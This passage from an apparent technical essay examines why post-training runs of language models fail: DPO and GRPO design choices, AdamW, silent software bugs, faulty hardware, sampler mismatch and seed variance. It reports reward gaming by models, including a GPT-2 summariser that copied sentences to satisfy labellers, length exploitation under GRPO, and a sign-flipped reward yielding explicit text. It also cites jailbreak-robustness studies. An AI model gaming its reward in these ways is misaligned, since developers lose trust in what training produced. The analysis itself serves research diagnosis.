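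DPO was sensitive to details too. On a safety dataset, Xu and colleagues got safe answers only 55.4% of the time when they started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset, the rate rose to 71.8%. Filtering the comparisons raised it to 95.8% but made the model less helpful.

One of their arguments against DPO does not depend on tuning. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO lowers

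−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), π is the model being trained, π₀ is the reference model and β sets how closely the two should agree. Suppose that there are three possible answers, that the reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and that the only comparison prefers the first to the second. The loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer's probability is 0. A model that gives the third answer 90% of the time can therefore minimise it, although nobody ever judged that answer. PPO's drift penalty rules this out, because it becomes infinite when the model gives an answer that the reference model never gives. This is a difference between the techniques themselves, though it concerns what the loss permits and a given DPO run need not end up there.

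*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms on five datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across the paper's benchmarks. With DPO, changing only the dataset produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer who describes a technique as "DPO on human preferences" therefore leaves out the choice of dataset, which mattered most in these experiments.

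### Corrections to GRPO

For reasoning tasks, many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the program scores them. An answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The program also divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that removes both divisions.

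If a model answers a prompt eight times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, seven right answers give a standard deviation of 0.33. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65. If four are right, the advantages are all 1 or −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Dividing by length causes a different problem, because a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the model can reduce that penalty by making its wrong answers longer.

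Sources disagree about whether Dr. GRPO repairs an implementation or replaces a technique. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, presents it as a one-line fix, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* covers the choice of length normalisation under implementation. However, the divisions by length and by standard deviation were both in GRPO's published formula, so a program that performs them implements GRPO correctly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes the training objective. If p is the model's chance of solving a prompt, then with large groups, and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99, so a small gain at p = 0.99 counts about five times as much as the same gain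 at p = 0.5. Removing this division therefore gives a different objective, which may well be a better one.

Besides changing the two biases, the correction also changes the size of the loss. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the standard deviation can shrink the loss by a factor of nearly 3 for groups of eight, while removing the length without replacing it with a constant can enlarge it by a factor of 1,000 or more. Adam cancels most of a constant factor because it divides each gradient by its usual size, but limits on gradient size and other terms in the loss don't adjust this way. A developer who sees an improvement should therefore check that a different step size didn't cause it.

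The change to the standard deviation also does not remove every bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that groups with all answers right or all wrong provide no signal, which distorts the groups that remain. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, a group of eight with at least one success has an average success rate of about 15%. The program compares each answer with this inflated average and so undervalues the rare correct ones. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this error but does not remove it.

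### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a model's score even without a reward for correct answers, the one part that seems certain to belong to the technique. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave rewards at random instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

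Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so researchers have looked for another cause of the model's improvement. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far each update pushes a word's probability. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing up a word with probability 0.01 once it passes 0.012, but a word with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Training can then strengthen what the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helped it answer correctly.

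*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the contamination and clipping explanations, because the bias from clipping seems too small and some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

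*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the general idea that random rewards can bring out an existing ability. Researchers gave an OLMo-2 model strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem, and rewarded its answers at random in both cases. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was included.

The exact mechanism is still unknown, but a developer who trains this Qwen model with correct rewards and sees a gain of 29 points can't attribute the whole gain to the rewards being correct. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much the correct rewards added.

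### AdamW: a bug fix or a new technique?

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step, which discourages extreme values. Developers long treated it as the same thing as L2 regularisation, which adds (λ/2)θ² to the loss for each weight θ. In plain gradient descent they are the same. If g is the gradient of the original loss, the penalty adds λθ to it, and the update is

θ ← θ − α(g + λθ) = (1 − αλ)θ − αg.

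Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − αλ and then follows the gradient as usual.

Adam breaks this equivalence. If a program adds λθ to the gradient before Adam processes it, the running averages m and v include the penalty. The update is α m̂/(√v̂ + ε), so Adam divides the penalty by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient. Take two weights of size 1 whose gradients fluctuate around zero with typical sizes of 10 and 0.1, and let α = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The penalty shrinks the first weight by about 0.000001 per step and the second by about 0.0001, a hundred times as much.

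Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed taking the decay out of the gradient. In their method, AdamW, m and v come from g alone, and the program shrinks the weight separately:

θ ← θ − α m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − αλθ.

Both weights in the example now shrink by 0.00001. Loshchilov and Hutter reported better results on new images and found that developers could tune the learning rate and the decay more independently.

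The paper that introduced AdamW was titled *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam* as a 2017 preprint and *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* when it was published in 2019. Both titles are defensible. If a developer's description of the technique required each weight to shrink by the same proportion, the old code departed from it and AdamW fixed a bug. If the description required Adam to minimise the loss plus an L2 penalty, the old code was correct and AdamW is a new technique. AdamW's better results don't show which it is, since a new technique can improve on a correct implementation of an old one.

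"AdamW" now also refers to two different formulas, so a recipe that gives only "AdamW, weight decay 0.01" is ambiguous. The formula above is PyTorch's, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter's published formula multiplies it only by a schedule factor, which is 1 if the schedule is constant. With λ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.000001 and a constant schedule, PyTorch's decay removes about 0.001% of a weight over 1,000 steps. The published formula would remove more than 99.99% of it unless gradient updates offset the decay.

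### How tuning decides the winner

Comparisons between optimizers depend heavily on which settings the researchers try. Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, start from the fact that some optimizers contain others as special cases. If Adam's ε is much larger than √v̂, the denominator is nearly constant and the update becomes

θ ← θ − (α/ε) m̂,

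which is essentially gradient descent with momentum, an older method that follows a running average of gradients. Adam at its best settings therefore can't do worse than momentum, provided that the search covers large values of both ε and α.

Researchers often left Adam's ε at its default and tuned only the learning rate, which prevents Adam from approximating momentum. Choi and colleagues repeated an image-classification experiment from a 2017 study in which Adam had performed worse than simpler methods. When they tuned more hyperparameters, the differences disappeared. They concluded that the range of settings searched may be the single most important explanation for published rankings of optimizers.

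The same problem affects comparisons of alignment methods. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 of its variants, all at the same learning rate. No variant did significantly better than DPO on school mathematics problems, and one, SimPO, did 11.5 points worse. SimPO scores an answer by multiplying its average log-probability per token by β, and requires the preferred answer's score to exceed the other's by a margin γ. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so a lead of one unit in average log-probability added only 0.1 to the difference in scores, when the required margin was 0.5.

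*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search over β from 2 to 10, roughly the range that SimPO's inventors tried, and over four learning rates, all lower than Li's. On an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO averaged 62.4 across 11 benchmarks, one point behind DPO. The models, data and tests differ from Li's, so this doesn't prove that Li's settings caused the large deficit. SimPO also came out ahead in Li's experiments with 7-billion-parameter models. But Li's result concerns SimPO at one setting, and a developer who used the inventors' settings would have been testing a different claim.

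Li's failure to find a winner is also weaker evidence than it seems. The best variant scored 4.1 points above DPO but missed the threshold, which Li had made stricter to account for 19 comparisons. Five runs per method were too few to show that the methods are equal.

Careful tuning takes a lot of compute, and its results may not carry over. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) found that the best learning rate for DPO changes with model size and that good settings for one dataset don't transfer to another. But some differences between algorithms remain after tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with tuned rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers and trains on the correct ones. On the same prompts, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher, and it was still 7.7 points ahead when the researchers repeated the sampling and training.

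### A rule for assigning details

These cases suggest that a detail belongs to the technique if changing it, within what the written description allows, changes whether the promised result occurs. In the invented example, the developers promised that preference training would bring false statements below 2%. They can train with both versions of Adam, using several seeds and tuning the learning rate for each version. If both end below 2%, the choice between them is part of the implementation, and the developers can leave it open. If one ends at 1.5% and the other at 6%, they have to name the version in the description.

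We can decide whether some details belong to the technique without running an experiment. For example, the formula shows that dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO maximises, so this step belongs in the description even if GRPO scores the same without it on one benchmark.

Developers can use the rule to improve the description for future runs, but not to excuse an earlier run. A reversed reward, like the one a coding error produced in a 2019 OpenAI run, departs from the technique on any reading of its description. But if the description left open a detail that turned out to matter, the run followed the technique as stated, and developers need new runs to test the narrower claim that specifies the detail.

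A useful description of a technique has to leave some details of the code open, and the developers need evidence that those details don't matter. If the complete code were the technique, a bug in the code would also be part of the technique, and hardly any software fault could count as a departure from it. Claims about the technique would also help few other developers, because they will use different models, libraries and data.

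That evidence will always be incomplete, because details, like hyperparameters, have too many combinations to test. Developers usually change one detail at a time, so they can miss interactions. For example, if a run needs only one of its two ways of normalising rewards, removing either one does no harm, but removing both ruins the run.

Whether a detail belongs to the technique can also depend on what the developers measure. Huang and colleagues found that one optional way of normalising rewards made the AI judge prefer the summaries less often, but it also made them shorter, and the difference largely disappeared when summaries of equal length were compared. Whether this normalisation belongs to the technique depends on whether the developers promised summaries that people prefer or better summaries of a given length.

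## Checking whether the run did what the technique says

Once a written description names the details that matter, developers can compare a run with it. In the clearest mismatches, the code does the opposite of what the description requires, as in an example OpenAI published in 2019.

### A reversed reward

OpenAI wanted GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how people read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and PPO then trained the language model to maximise

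R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the model before this training. The second term is the drift penalty, which on average equals β times the KL divergence between the two models. Without it, a test version of the model filled its continuations with repeated words.

Someone then reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that, because the instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the passage it was given. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line.

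The formula explains why the text was explicit but still fluent. For a fixed β, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β),

and reversing the reward changes r to −r in the exponent. The table works this out for three continuations, with invented rewards and β = 0.5.

| Continuation | Reward | Before training | Correct signs | Reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 60% | 17% | 13% |
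| Cheerful | 1 | 39% | 83% | 1% |
| Explicit | −3 | 1% | under 0.001% | 86% |

Both policies start from ρ, so a nonsense string that GPT-2 would almost never write stays rare in both. If the penalty were reversed, training would reward the model for moving away from ρ. The best policy would then put all its probability on one continuation, usually gibberish, to which GPT-2 assigns almost no probability.

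According to OpenAI, the language stayed natural because the bug reversed the penalty as well as the reward. However, reversing each term once gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which leads to gibberish. The explanation fits the formula if the bug reversed the whole of R, including the penalty, and then reversed the penalty again. The two reversals of the penalty cancel out, leaving −r − β log(π/ρ), whose best policy is the one in the last column. This outcome was worse than gibberish, which would have been harmless.

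This case comes close to meeting all three conditions for blaming the run. The reorganised code was supposed to do the same as the old code, so a standard existed before the failure. A reviewer could have found the wrong sign by comparing the code with the formula, without seeing any of the model's text. The method worked with the correct sign. Labellers preferred a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original GPT-2 88% of the time, and models trained on 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons did about as well. These runs were not an exact test of the third condition, which would need pairs of runs differing only in the sign. But the formula shows that the wrong sign would produce this particular failure, so another explanation is unlikely.

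### Why most errors stay hidden

Anyone who read a sample from that model would have known something was wrong. Most errors are harder to notice, because the training program improves whatever quantity the code computes and reports that same quantity as its measure of progress. If the reward is reversed, for example, the number the program maximises still goes up.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes such an error in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for post-training. GRPO's drift penalty needs a separate correction for each token, but under one setting the code used an average over the whole answer. The training loss fell normally. A contributor eventually found the error by cross-checking the code, and nobody knows how many runs it affected.

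Code that is correct in one setting can be wrong in another. For example, a program might average the loss within each small batch and then average the results. This is harmless in pretraining, because developers pack texts together so that every batch has the same number of tokens. In fine-tuning, the number of tokens varies. If one batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the true average is 1.2, but the program gets 2 because it counts each token in the short batch nine times as much as a token in the long one.

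*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this error in three post-training libraries, OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, where it affected almost every training step. Fixing it measurably improved the fine-tuned models, although a second bug, in an optimizer that does part of its work on the CPU, had a larger effect. Both bugs made supervised fine-tuning look weaker than it was, so newer methods looked better by comparison. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the averaging error has returned several times after developers fixed it.

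A disappointing result doesn't necessarily lead anyone to the bug either. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) point out in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* that noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability can produce the same symptoms as a bug. These causes are so common that developers often assume one of them is responsible, and the bug can go unnoticed indefinitely. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that the technique doesn't work.

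### Proving that code matches its formula

Selsam and colleagues tried to rule out implementation errors altogether. They wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean, a language for programs, theorems and proofs, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + e^x). Suppose a programmer enters its derivative as 1/(1 + e^x) and tries to prove that this is right. After applying the rules of calculus, Lean still requires a proof that

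1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x),

which is false for every x except 0. The proof fails, and the right-hand side shows what the program should have computed.

Certigrad's main theorem is that the gradients the program samples equal, on average, the true gradient of the expected loss. Selsam and colleagues proved this and then used the program to train a small image model about as well as TensorFlow did.

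Certigrad's theorem is about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. For speed, Certigrad also relied on an unverified library for matrix arithmetic, so the guarantee holds only if that library is correct. A similar proof could have caught OpenAI's reversed sign if the theorem had named R as the quantity to maximise, but it would not have checked the quality of the human comparisons. Today's large runs also depend on far more unverified software than Certigrad did.

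### Learning what a healthy run looks like

Checking some simple rules while the model trains takes fewer resources. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 88 silent errors and traced about a third each to users' code and training frameworks, and 12% to hardware. One of the errors affected BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022.

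BLOOM was too large for one GPU, so the program split most layers across several. It gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalisation layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A bug in the optimizer limited the size of their gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies slowly diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the divergence after 10 days, while they were investigating a different problem, and needed another 9 to merge the copies and limit the damage.

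Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that automatically infers rules such as "these copies must be equal". It records what happens in example programs that work and proposes rules from a few templates, such as two values matching or one operation coming before another. It then determines when each rule applies and checks the rules during a new run. A run on two GPUs was enough for it to infer the rule that BLOOM's training run had broken.

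TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced real silent errors within one training iteration. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients caught only two. TrainCheck missed the other two errors because it doesn't track ordinary variables. One was a miscalculated number of steps, which made training stop early, and the other was a fault in the code that saves the model. TrainCheck also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. In one, the optimizer held an outdated set of parameters, so training never changed the model.

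These rules describe what training programs normally do, which may not be what a particular technique requires. OpenAI's reversed reward would probably have passed, since the optimizer updated the right parameters and ran its operations in the right order. TrainCheck also stores only a short code for each array of numbers, which shows whether two arrays are equal but not how large their values are. It therefore can't detect a learning rate that is too high.

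### Comparing with a reference run

Engineers often run a suspect program beside one they trust and compare the loss curves. Small errors are easy to miss this way, because the loss combines the results of millions of operations. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the two runs bit by bit after each major operation, such as a normalisation layer, and looks for the first difference.

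The two runs have to use the same mathematics, data, starting weights and random choices. They also have to add numbers in the same order, because rounding can make the total depend on the order. In the usual 64-bit format, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. OpGuard controls these harmless sources of variation. It leaves the timing of parallel operations alone, because correct code should give the same result whatever the timing. Any remaining difference is therefore strong evidence of a fault.

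ByteDance uses OpGuard on its own training runs. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts spent five days changing settings and swapping components without finding the cause. It was a race condition in code that had been in PyTorch for seven years. Race conditions are errors that appear only when parallel operations happen in a certain order, and this one had corrupted a few numbers in one gradient. The losses first differed from those of a correct run by about 0.00001. Engineers estimate that OpGuard would have led them to the cause in 15 minutes.

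OpGuard located the faulty operation in all 20 ByteDance failures that engineers used it to investigate, and in 8 of 10 bugs from open-source projects. The method particularly suits reorganised code, which should compute exactly what the old code did. If OpenAI had run the same update on its code from before and after its 2019 change, the results would have differed immediately.

However, comparing two runs doesn't reveal an error they share, and it makes a deliberate change to the method look like a fault. In the invented example from earlier, in which one file of comparisons had its columns reversed, two runs that read that file would agree to the last bit. A proof or TrainCheck would miss the error too, because the code handles the file correctly. To find it, somebody has to compare the file with the raters' original records.

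AI agents can take over some of this reading. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained a small language model to repair machine-learning projects containing planted bugs. In a project with ten bugs, the original model kept rewriting the main file and repaired none, while the trained version repaired all ten in 20 turns. It found the last three because the project's score was still below a known baseline. Developers of a new alignment technique have no such baseline, since they don't yet know how well a correct implementation would do.

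### Finding faulty hardware

Correct code can still give wrong results on a faulty machine. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes an investigation at the AI company Adept that began when the loss in a large training run became NaN ("not a number"). The team restarted the run from an earlier checkpoint, and the NaN came back at a different step. The change of step was suspicious but proved little, because training normally varies slightly between attempts.

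They therefore made the training fully deterministic, so that healthy machines would produce identical numbers. The restarted runs now matched exactly until a NaN appeared, each time at a different step. Then one run produced a slightly different loss instead of a NaN, which nobody would have noticed in an ordinary run. The hardware's error correction didn't detect the mistake because it protects numbers in memory, and the mistake was in a calculation.

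To find the faulty machine, they ran the same deterministic job separately on every machine until one gave a different result, which happened within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, the training run continued for weeks without a NaN. Elsen and colleagues found that machines that fail this test usually do so within 1,000 seconds and almost never after 10,000, so the test takes fairly little time. Manufacturers' own checks are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues report that OpGuard identified 21 faulty machines at ByteDance, all of which had passed those checks.

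Developers can also detect some of these errors during training. In the simplest arrangement, each machine computes gradients from its share of the data, the machines add these up, and each applies the total to its own copy of the model. If a machine applies the total incorrectly, its copy will differ from the others, and comparing checksums will reveal the error. But if it computes its gradients incorrectly, the error enters the total, every machine applies the same wrong update, and the checksums still match. Developers would have to repeat the calculation to find the error. They also often divide large models between machines, which leaves no copies to compare.

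A proven hardware fault doesn't by itself explain a model's bad behaviour. Elsen and colleagues think that very small errors probably disappear in the ordinary noise of training, so developers who blame the hardware also need to show that the error was large enough to matter.

### When two correct programs disagree

Reinforcement learning has a source of error that is harder to classify. For speed, developers generate a model's answers with one program, such as vLLM, and compute the gradients with another, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but the probabilities differ slightly because the programs use different low-level code and round differently. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Yao and colleagues with reporting this difference between vLLM and FSDP in 2025.

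The difference matters because of how the gradient works. If A(y) is an answer's advantage, the basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, uses the formula

gradient of expected reward = E[A(y) ∇ log π(y)],

where the average is over answers drawn from π itself. If the sampling program actually draws from q and the training program differentiates p, the result is in general not the gradient of the expected reward under either distribution. Multiplying each term by p(y)/q(y) would correct it. In practice, developers usually correct each token separately and cap the ratio, since a few extreme values could otherwise dominate an update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting the next token in this way leaves the distribution of the text before it uncorrected.

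The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. The paper compares two runs that trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, one sampling with vLLM and the other with VeXact. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on separate test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the test score reached 0.534.

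The usual warning signs can fail here too. In a GRPO experiment with a smaller model, the training program recalculated the probabilities of the sampled tokens, as many implementations do. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while estimates of how far the policy was moving stayed almost flat. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93, and training was also stable with two other seeds. The average difference between the two programs' probabilities was small, but for some tokens one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

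Some mismatches are clearly bugs. For example, a sampling program may leave out unlikely tokens but report probabilities as if it had considered them all, and a developer can correct the reported probabilities. It is less clear whether rounding differences are bugs, because each program computes the model's formula about as accurately as its number format allows, and a reviewer could read both programs without finding an error.

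Whether the run did what the technique says depends on how the developers described the technique. If they specified that the answers must come from the policy they are updating, the mismatch is a departure. An investigator can measure the mismatch by giving both programs the same text, regardless of what happened to the reward, and the VeXact experiments show that removing it can prevent the collapse. If the developers wrote only "GRPO with vLLM and FSDP", the run matches their description, but they used a slightly different algorithm from the one in their formula without declaring the change.

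The remedies also differ in whether they change the implementation or the technique. Making the two programs agree fixes the implementation without changing the formula. Capping the ratios or discarding answers with too large a mismatch changes the loss, so it belongs in the description of the technique. *QaRL* (2026) explains that the ratio that corrects the mismatch is separate from PPO's own ratio, which compares the policy before and after an update, so a developer can't assume that PPO already corrects the mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, a combination of capping and discarding came close to the results without any mismatch.

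Nearly every run that uses two such programs has some mismatch between them, including successful runs. Developers who find a mismatch in a failed run therefore know very little about whether it caused the failure until they remove it and train again.

### Failures with nothing to repair

Dewhurst thinks there are only hardware problems and design errors, and no errors in computing itself. This suggests a simple way to sort all these cases. Adept had a hardware problem, while OpenAI's reversed reward was a programming error, which Dewhurst counts as a design error. Dewhurst also has a practical reason for avoiding the word "miscomputation", which is that using one name for programming errors and broken components hides the fact that they require different diagnoses and remedies.

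Rounding differences between two programs fit this scheme less easily, since the hardware works and each program does what its designers intended. Dewhurst could call this a design error by whoever combined the programs. But if the code follows the description exactly and the trained model still flatters its users, the saying Dewhurst quotes, "garbage in, garbage out", would put the blame on the people who chose the data or the method. "Design error" would then cover both a run that departed from the technique and a technique that doesn't work, which developers need to tell apart. The scheme also has no category for an unlucky seed, where nobody made a mistake and nothing broke.

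Dewhurst's psychiatric example is closer to the situation of trained models. A child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home may later be diagnosed with conduct disorder in a safer one. On the view Dewhurst takes from the philosopher Justin Garson, nothing in the child has malfunctioned; the behaviour no longer suits the child's environment. Similarly, a model can learn behaviour that earned high rewards in training but isn't what its developers wanted.

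In OpenAI's 2019 project, the researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, this time with the correct signs. They told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate and which labellers can check for quickly. The model copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. Ziegler and colleagues blamed a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labellers judged.

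A proof that the code matched the formula, a reference run, and a hardware test can establish that developers ran the technique they described, but they would not have revealed this problem. To find out whether the technique works, developers have to look at what it produces, and one run may not be enough.

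## Repeating the run to separate bad luck from a bad technique

Suppose the developers in the invented example find that the comparison files match the raters' records, the code computes the right loss and the machines pass their tests, yet the model still makes a false statement in 9% of its answers. They may then say that the run was unlucky. To judge this explanation, they need to train again with the same method and see how much the results vary.

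### How small differences grow

Runs with different seeds differ starting at the first step. Runs with the same seed can also differ because of nondeterminism, for example when a GPU adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds differently. One might expect such tiny differences to average out over a long run.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this on small image classifiers. They copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both to the end with the same data in the same order and no other randomness. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, θ and θ′, in different proportions and measured how much worse the mixtures were. With ℓ for the loss, the "barrier" between the networks is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

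ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′).

If the barrier is near zero, the mixtures work about as well as the two copies, which suggests that the copies reached the same solution. A high barrier suggests they reached different ones.

At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a high barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through, and by halfway only very large changes had an effect. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network made training less sensitive to these changes, but did not remove the effect.

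Post-training is usually more stable because it starts from a pretrained model. But on two language tasks, Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning a BERT model was most sensitive when it started from the most heavily pretrained version. A high barrier doesn't mean that either network is bad, since the networks in these experiments ended with similar accuracy.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of divergence in language models with 1 billion parameters. They started several runs from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings. The weights differed by about 2.5 millionths of their overall size after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. They also repeated a complete run that another group had trained on different hardware. The rerun's final weights were 94.4% as far from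 the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

Other training programs are fully deterministic, which can also mislead developers. Li, who compared DPO with 19 variants, found that DPO scored exactly 51.18% on school mathematics with each of three seeds. The part of PyTorch that shuffles the data had kept its default seed of 0, whatever seed Li chose, and nothing else in the program varied. Li had therefore trained the same model three times, so the identical scores amounted to a single run and didn't show that the method was stable. After Li fixed the bug, the three seeds gave 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original figure.

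### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour

Models with different weights may behave differently in ways that matter to their developers, though they don't always. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The test score then gives no reason to prefer one of these models, although they may behave very differently elsewhere. Chang and colleagues cite this work for the finding that models differing only in their seed can have nearly equal accuracy but make different individual predictions and score differently on measures of bias.

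*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six speech recognition runs that differed only in their seed. The models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on LibriSpeech, the kind of speech they had trained on, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. A developer who tested only on LibriSpeech would have thought the six models were interchangeable.

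Seeds also affect safety measurements. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share after four epochs of fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the increase can be attributed to the method, although its exact size depended partly on luck.

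Some of that luck may come from the measurement. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and Fraser and colleagues got different scores when they tested the same fine-tuned model five times. Developers should therefore test the finished model more than once, or set it to always output the most likely next word, before they attribute a poor score to the training seed.

How much a seed matters also depends on what the developers promised. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, so they spent several weeks building five more datasets, none of which helped. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point gap was larger than any of the differences between datasets and training methods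 that they had been trying to explain. But all three models reasoned in Greek, so every run would count as a success unless the developers had also promised a score above 75, which one run missed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos read the low score as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation, because the other two scores were so close together. The weak model did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which runs from many seeds form a successful group and a failing group. An average hides this pattern, and a few runs can easily miss it. If a method fails in 20% of runs, three runs will all succeed about half the time. When results fall into two groups, developers should report the probability of failure, which is the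 δ in the claim that runs succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

### One hundred and fifty models with the same safety training

The most detailed evidence about chance and safety training comes from Chang and colleagues. They used 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in their seed. They gave every base model the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They ran it with two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models.

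They then gave each model 3,212 harmful requests, worded in ways that might get past its safety training, and collected 20 answers to each. An automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. This gave each model a list of 3,212 failure rates, and the correlation between two lists measures how far two models fail on the same requests. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how closely each model's failure rates in one half of its answers match those in the other half.

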